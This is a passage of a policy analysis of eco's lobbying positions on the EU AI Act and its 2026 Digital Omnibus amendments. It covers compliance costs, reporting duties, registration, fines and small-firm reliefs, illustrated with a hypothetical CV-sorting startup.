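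The duty stayed in the 2024 law as Article 50, and since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot (Bergt, 2026, *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*). By then eco had dropped the futility argument. In March 2026 it asked for the Commission's AI Office to enforce the article. It objected mainly to watermarks in AI-generated text, which it wanted to defer until reliable technology exists.

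### What compliance would cost

The Commission estimated in its memorandum that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and users might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Renda and colleagues calculated higher figures in the study behind this estimate. They listed the tasks each requirement involves, estimated the time for each task and checked the results with experts. Staff time came to €10,977 per system, and external data, services and extra staff raised the total to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost. They expected the cost to be about 36 per cent lower by 2025, because companies would do some of this work anyway and learn with practice. The Commission may have counted only staff time, since €10,977 less 36 per cent is about €7,000.

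The largest item was the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and get one product through an outside assessment, and then €71,400 a year. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used the study to produce a much more alarming estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost of one high-risk system to a small or mid-sized firm at up to €400,000, about 40 per cent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million.

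| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Renda and colleagues | Meeting the requirements, per system | €29,277 |
| Renda and colleagues | New quality management system and outside assessment of one product | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Mueller | One high-risk system at a small or mid-sized firm | Up to €400,000 |
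| Mueller | EU economy over five years | €31 billion |

CEPS, which had led the study, objected in September. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) attributed the €31 billion to an error by Mueller, who had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. He had also ignored what companies already do. The study's yearly figures for Europe, including conformity assessment, add up to about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025.

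CEPS was right about the error, but it had only assumed the 10 per cent figure. Scaling up the study's total cost to the 18 and 58 per cent from appliedAI's later test gives roughly €8 billion and €26 billion. The higher figure is unlikely, but it shows how much the cost depends on the boundaries that eco had called unclear.

The dispute over small firms is harder to settle in the Commission's favour. Tech Monitor reported that an EU official called the €400,000 figure false. CEPS suspected that Mueller had reached it by adding the €330,000 to the first year's €71,400. The sum is close to the study's upper estimate for a company with 100 staff, but the study's estimate for one with 50 is €216,000 to €319,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left quality management out of their assessment because most companies making AI already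 have a system for it, so counting it would be "misleading". Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one.

Their formula treats about half of most set-up costs as fixed and scales the rest with the number of staff. For the CV firm, it gives a first-year cost of €172,000 to €244,000. Removing the outside audits, which Annex VI does not require, leaves about €127,000 to €180,000. Almost half of the lower figure is the salary of a full-time compliance officer, who would be the firm's sixth employee.

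These numbers are rough because they rest largely on one expert's figures for a company of 100 people, and a rule proportionate to size should not require a five-person firm to hire a compliance officer. The study also left out legal advice and the cost of entering the market late, which would raise the total. Even at half the estimate, the firm would pay far more than the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000. The study is the best evidence for eco's view that the duties were too heavy, and eco could have cited it, because it appeared several months before eco's paper.

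### Late standards and postponed duties

The 2024 law kept all the duties discussed here, often in softer wording, and was due to apply them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready in time. The delay also mattered for costs, because the European Commission had expected, in its *Explanatory Memorandum*, that standards and guidance would keep them low. Without a standard, the CV firm could still assess itself but would have to work out alone how accurate a ranking must be. The Commission has since acknowledged that several of its original cost estimates may have been too low (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

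In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties until standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would apply six months after that for Annex III systems and twelve months after for AI in regulated products, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. eco welcomed tying the duties to the availability of these tools but wanted transition periods of up to 24 months, arguing that companies need longer to set up governance, documentation and risk management. It also wanted more time for general-purpose AI models. eco listed common specifications among the tools whose availability should count, although it had wanted to delete them in 2021.

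Tying the duties to finished standards makes sense, because a company that builds its procedures too early may have to rebuild them. The case for a further 24 months is weaker, because companies had known the main requirements since 2024 and much of the work eco described, such as documenting training data, can begin without a standard. A delay also harms the people the duties protect, because an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in that time cannot rely on them. Niestadt noted that NGOs and citizens had disputed the need for a new timetable.

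The final amendment kept the December 2027 and August 2028 dates, so providers of Annex III systems have 16 months more than under the 2024 law. The sooner the standards bodies finish a standard, the more of that time providers will have to work from it.

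## What did eco want from regulators, and for smaller companies?

eco feared that a provider of high-risk AI selling in several EU countries would have to keep several enforcement authorities informed, each with its own procedures. It thought this would hurt SMEs more than large IT companies, which may already have contacts in those countries. In August 2021 it therefore asked for a single place to report to, a single authority in each country and no duty to register AI systems. It also wanted lower fines and supported a few measures meant for small companies.

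### Reporting to several countries

eco's request for a "one-stop shop" concerned three reporting duties, in Articles 16(h), 22 and 62. A provider would report once, and the authorities would pass the information on to each other.

eco misread the first of these duties. It thought Article 16(h) would burden developers with "communicating the use of the system to several authorities". In fact a provider had to tell the authorities only about non-compliance and what it had done to correct it. As long as the CV-sorting tool met the requirements, the five-person firm would never send such a notice, however many countries it sold in.

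Article 22 required providers to notify the authorities immediately when they knew that their system posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty covered only countries where the provider had made the system available, although eco wrote that companies would have to inform the authorities of all member states. Article 62, on serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, required the provider to report only to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, within 15 days of learning of it.

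eco's argument still holds for a fault that appears everywhere at once. Suppose the CV firm sells in Germany, Austria and France and discovers that its tool ranks women below equally qualified men. It would have to notify three authorities immediately, at the moment when its five people should be repairing the tool. The French authority could also ask for the documentation in French, because Article 23 let each country choose the language. A large company may have lawyers in Paris and Vienna, but the CV firm does not.

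With a one-stop shop, the firm would notify the German authority, which would inform the other two. Nobody would lose protection if the German authority forwarded the notice promptly. This was one of eco's best requests, although eco weakened it by presenting an exceptional duty as routine and overlooking the language rule.

The 2024 law did not create a one-stop shop of this kind. Providers must still report a serious incident to the authorities of each country where it occurred. In November 2025 the Commission proposed centralising supervision in a different way, which eco welcomed in March 2026. As Niestadt explains, the EU's AI Office would supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Those providers are mostly large companies. National authorities would still supervise a small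 firm that builds its tool on another company's model.

### One authority in each country

On Article 59, eco asked for a single national authority, or at least a single point of contact, because several authorities might make conflicting demands. The proposal already gave one authority the tasks of approving and monitoring notified bodies and checking AI systems on the market, unless a country had organisational or administrative reasons to divide them. Countries could also set up a central contact point.

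Most of the division of oversight that eco feared came from Article 63, on which it did not comment. That article gave AI in regulated products to the existing product authorities, AI in banks to the financial supervisors, and some AI for police and migration to data protection authorities or the bodies that already supervised those services. Changing Article 59 alone would have left this arrangement in place. The arrangement also has advantages for some companies, such as makers of medical devices, which already deal with a medical device authority and would have to answer to a second regulator if there were a separate AI authority.

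The 2024 law lets countries involve several authorities. According to the European Union's *Recital 153*, each country needs at least one authority to approve and monitor notified bodies and at least one to check products on sale (market surveillance). But the law also requires a single point of contact, which was eco's fallback request.

In May 2024, eco's *Eckpunktepapier zur Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2024) called for Germany to decide quickly on its authorities under the Act, give companies a central contact and adopt no national rules stricter than the EU's. Germany should have named the authorities by 2 August 2025, as the government's bill in the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 97/26* (2026) notes, but the ministry's draft was still open for comment that autumn.

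eco's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), dated 2 October, was broadly favourable. The draft made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications, energy and other networks, the central contact point and the market surveillance authority for most AI outside regulated products. eco acknowledged that the product authorities had specialist knowledge, but thought a single authority would be better in the long run. Until then it wanted binding arrangements for cooperation, enough expert staff at every authority involved and an advisory board that included business and civil society.

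eco also asked that a company's objection to an official decision suspend the decision, as far as EU law allows. Otherwise a small firm might have to stop trading before anyone had settled whether it had done wrong. That could ruin a firm that turns out to be innocent. But if the authority was right about a biased CV tool, the tool would go on rejecting people throughout the dispute, so an automatic suspension seems too generous.

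Others also found the planned structure too complicated. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) to extend the Bundesnetzagentur's remit to AI in regulated products. The German chambers of commerce called parts of the supervisory structure opaque (DIHK, 2026).

The final law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. It took effect on 29 July and put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge of market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed having these powers in one agency but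 wanted the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

Inside Germany, this gives the CV firm much of what eco wanted, because recruitment software is not a regulated product. It does not change the firm's dealings with Austria and France.

### Should companies have to register their systems?

Article 51 would make providers register Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them, and Article 60 would open the database to the public. eco wanted the registration duty removed because companies would already have to submit to supervision and declare that their systems complied. It doubted that a database would help. If there had to be one, eco wanted it to draw on reports from "notifying authorities" so that companies would have no extra work.

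A database built this way would have been almost empty. Notifying authorities supervise the notified bodies, which know only about the systems they assess themselves. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, including the provider of the CV tool, so no notifying authority would have had anything to report about the tool. Registration was how outsiders would learn that it existed. An authority could use the database to decide what to inspect, and a rejected applicant could use it to find out who made the software.

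The 2024 law kept the database and extended the duty to register to providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption for harmless systems. So the firm would have to register even a simple, searchable CV database that it had classified as exempt.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this additional duty. eco welcomed the proposal in March 2026 because it would save providers work and reduce the security risks of disclosing sensitive information about their systems. According to Niestadt, consumer and civil society organisations and the EU's data protection authorities opposed it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, thought a provider's decision that its system was not high-risk should not remain purely internal.

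Parliament and the Council then adopted their negotiating positions. On 13 April, eco and 14 other associations signed EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which recommended returning to the Commission's version. The signatories argued that an exemption from registration would spare companies and authorities disproportionate work while preserving the risk-based approach.

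The associations did not get the exemption. The final amendment keeps the duty but simplifies the information providers must enter, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Providers must also document why they consider a system exempt before they sell it, and an authority may ask to see that assessment.

This is a sensible compromise. The exemption depends on the provider's own judgement, and appliedAI's test had shown that companies often cannot tell whether a system is high-risk. An authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows the system exists. eco's security argument is weak because registration does not require a provider to publish its source code or training data.

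### Access to training data

Article 64 gave market surveillance authorities full access to the data that providers used to train and test their systems, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system retrieve data from another. eco found the demand for access understandable but the rule too detailed. It warned that an API might expose confidential data or create new security risks, depending on where it connected to the system. National authorities might also design their own interfaces and use them for purposes unrelated to the AI Act. eco asked for clear and proportionate rules to prevent such abuse.

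The concern about security was reasonable, because the CV firm's training data might include the careers of thousands of people, and a permanent remote connection would give attackers another way in. Oddly, the draft let an authority demand source code only where it was necessary to assess the system, but set no such condition for the data. eco did not point this out. It also did not mention the power to see source code, which many software companies would guard at least as closely as their data, or Article 70, which required the authorities to protect trade secrets.

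The 2024 law limits access to what the authorities need for their tasks. They may use an API only where appropriate and subject to security safeguards, which answers most of eco's objection.

### Fines

eco called the fines "inappropriately high". It cited a maximum of €30 million or 6 per cent of annual turnover for infringements, and €20 million or 5 per cent for "non-compliance". The second percentage was wrong, because the proposal said 4 per cent. eco also left out what separated the two levels. The higher one covered only the banned practices and the data requirements in Article 10.

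| Breach | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data requirements for high-risk AI | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The percentages refer to a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The proposal set the maximum fine at the percentage or a fixed sum, whichever was higher, so the fixed sum was the greater threat to a small firm. If the CV firm had a turnover of €500,000, 4 per cent would be €20,000, but the maximum fine for an ordinary breach would be €20 million, forty times its turnover. An authority would have had to consider the firm's size and would have been very unlikely to impose that much. Still, eco's warning of an "existential threat" was justified for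 small companies, and this comparison would have supported it better than the percentages did.

eco's remedy was to allow fines under the AI Act only where no other fine applied, for example under the GDPR. It wanted to prevent several fines from adding up. The proposal did require authorities to take account of earlier fines, but only those that other market surveillance authorities had imposed for the same infringement, so a GDPR fine would not have counted.

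Under a strict rule of this kind, however, a small GDPR fine could have protected the CV firm from any AI Act fine, even for a separate wrong. For example, the firm might have trained its tool on personal data it had no right to use, and the tool might also have discriminated against women. Because those wrongs affect two groups of people, it would be fairer to let the second authority reduce its fine in view of the first than to prevent it from imposing one.

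The 2024 law does roughly that. Authorities must consider fines imposed under other laws for the same conduct. The penalty chapter, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter XII*, also requires countries to take account of the interests and economic viability of SMEs. Most importantly, the maximum for an SME is now the lower of the two amounts. The CV firm's maximum fine for an ordinary breach falls from €20 million to €15,000. Large companies got lower maximums for most breaches but a higher one for banned practices.

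By October 2025 eco wanted Germany to respond to minor or first offences mainly with warnings and advice, especially in the early period. It accepted that penalties had to be effective and noticeable, and it no longer asked for other fines to take precedence. Its request for warnings and advice fits within the 2024 law, which allows warnings.

### Help for smaller companies

Although eco often mentioned SMEs, it asked for an exemption specifically for them only once, under Article 17 on quality management. It wanted SMEs to be excluded from the duty or given "a comparable provision". This could have removed the CV firm's largest compliance cost. But the exclusion would have covered any company within the SME limits, including one with 200 staff whose software ranked millions of applicants. The harm an AI system can do depends on its use and reach, and even a small company's system can be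 widely used.

The 2024 law did not exclude SMEs. It lets most companies with fewer than ten staff meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which should help the CV firm. SMEs may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation. In May 2024 eco urged the German government to push for that form to involve as little bureaucracy as possible.

eco welcomed Article 55 because it believed that conformity assessments "are to be reduced" in line with what small providers could afford. The article reduced only the fees for assessments. Since the CV firm would assess its own tool, it would pay no such fee and gain nothing from the reduction. The other measures in Article 55 were more useful to it: priority access to regulatory sandboxes, information about the law and, where appropriate, a dedicated channel for questions.

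eco fully supported the sandboxes. In one, the CV firm could find out before the launch whether its bias checks were good enough, but it would remain liable for any harm the tests caused to other people. In 2024, eco asked for free access for every developer. The law guarantees free access only to SMEs, which may still have to pay exceptional costs.

eco was too optimistic about what a company would get at the end. In the same 2024 paper it wrote that a successful test created a presumption that the system complied with the AI Act. The law only requires authorities and notified bodies to take the sandbox report "positively into account". In October 2025 eco asked for binding recognition of these reports, which would give companies much more certainty. It also wanted no penalties for breaches during testing, so that companies would dare to try risky ideas. The 2024 law already rules out administrative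 fines for participants that keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Protecting those that ignore the guidance would defeat the purpose of supervision.

Article 54 allowed companies in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop AI for certain public interests, such as public health, fighting crime or protecting the environment. eco wanted to allow this reuse for every product and service. It saw no major problem, because the company would already have collected the data lawfully.

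That argument overlooks the reason for the restriction. People who send a CV to apply for a job have not agreed to help develop a commercial product, even though the employer received their data lawfully. eco could instead have relied on the article's safeguards, which required companies to keep the data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people concerned and delete the data afterwards. These safeguards would make wider use less dangerous, but people would still have no say in how their data was used. The 2024 law added some public interests, including energy and transport safety, but did not open the rule to all products.

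In 2026 eco supported the Commission's proposal to extend several of the SME reliefs to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. Its reason was that growing digital companies face considerable costs in adjusting to regulation. It added that the need for so many exceptions showed how complicated the law was, and that the aim should be rules that companies of every size could manage.

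The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines both groups of companies. The regulation extends simplified technical documentation, proportionate quality management and proportionate penalties to small mid-caps, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal is done* (2026), an alert on the negotiations. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the Act's measures to support innovation now focus on small mid-caps too.

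eco got what it wanted here, but the savings are modest. The Commission expected the extension to save small mid-caps €2.5 million a year in total, as Niestadt reports, out of up to €429.5 million from the whole package.
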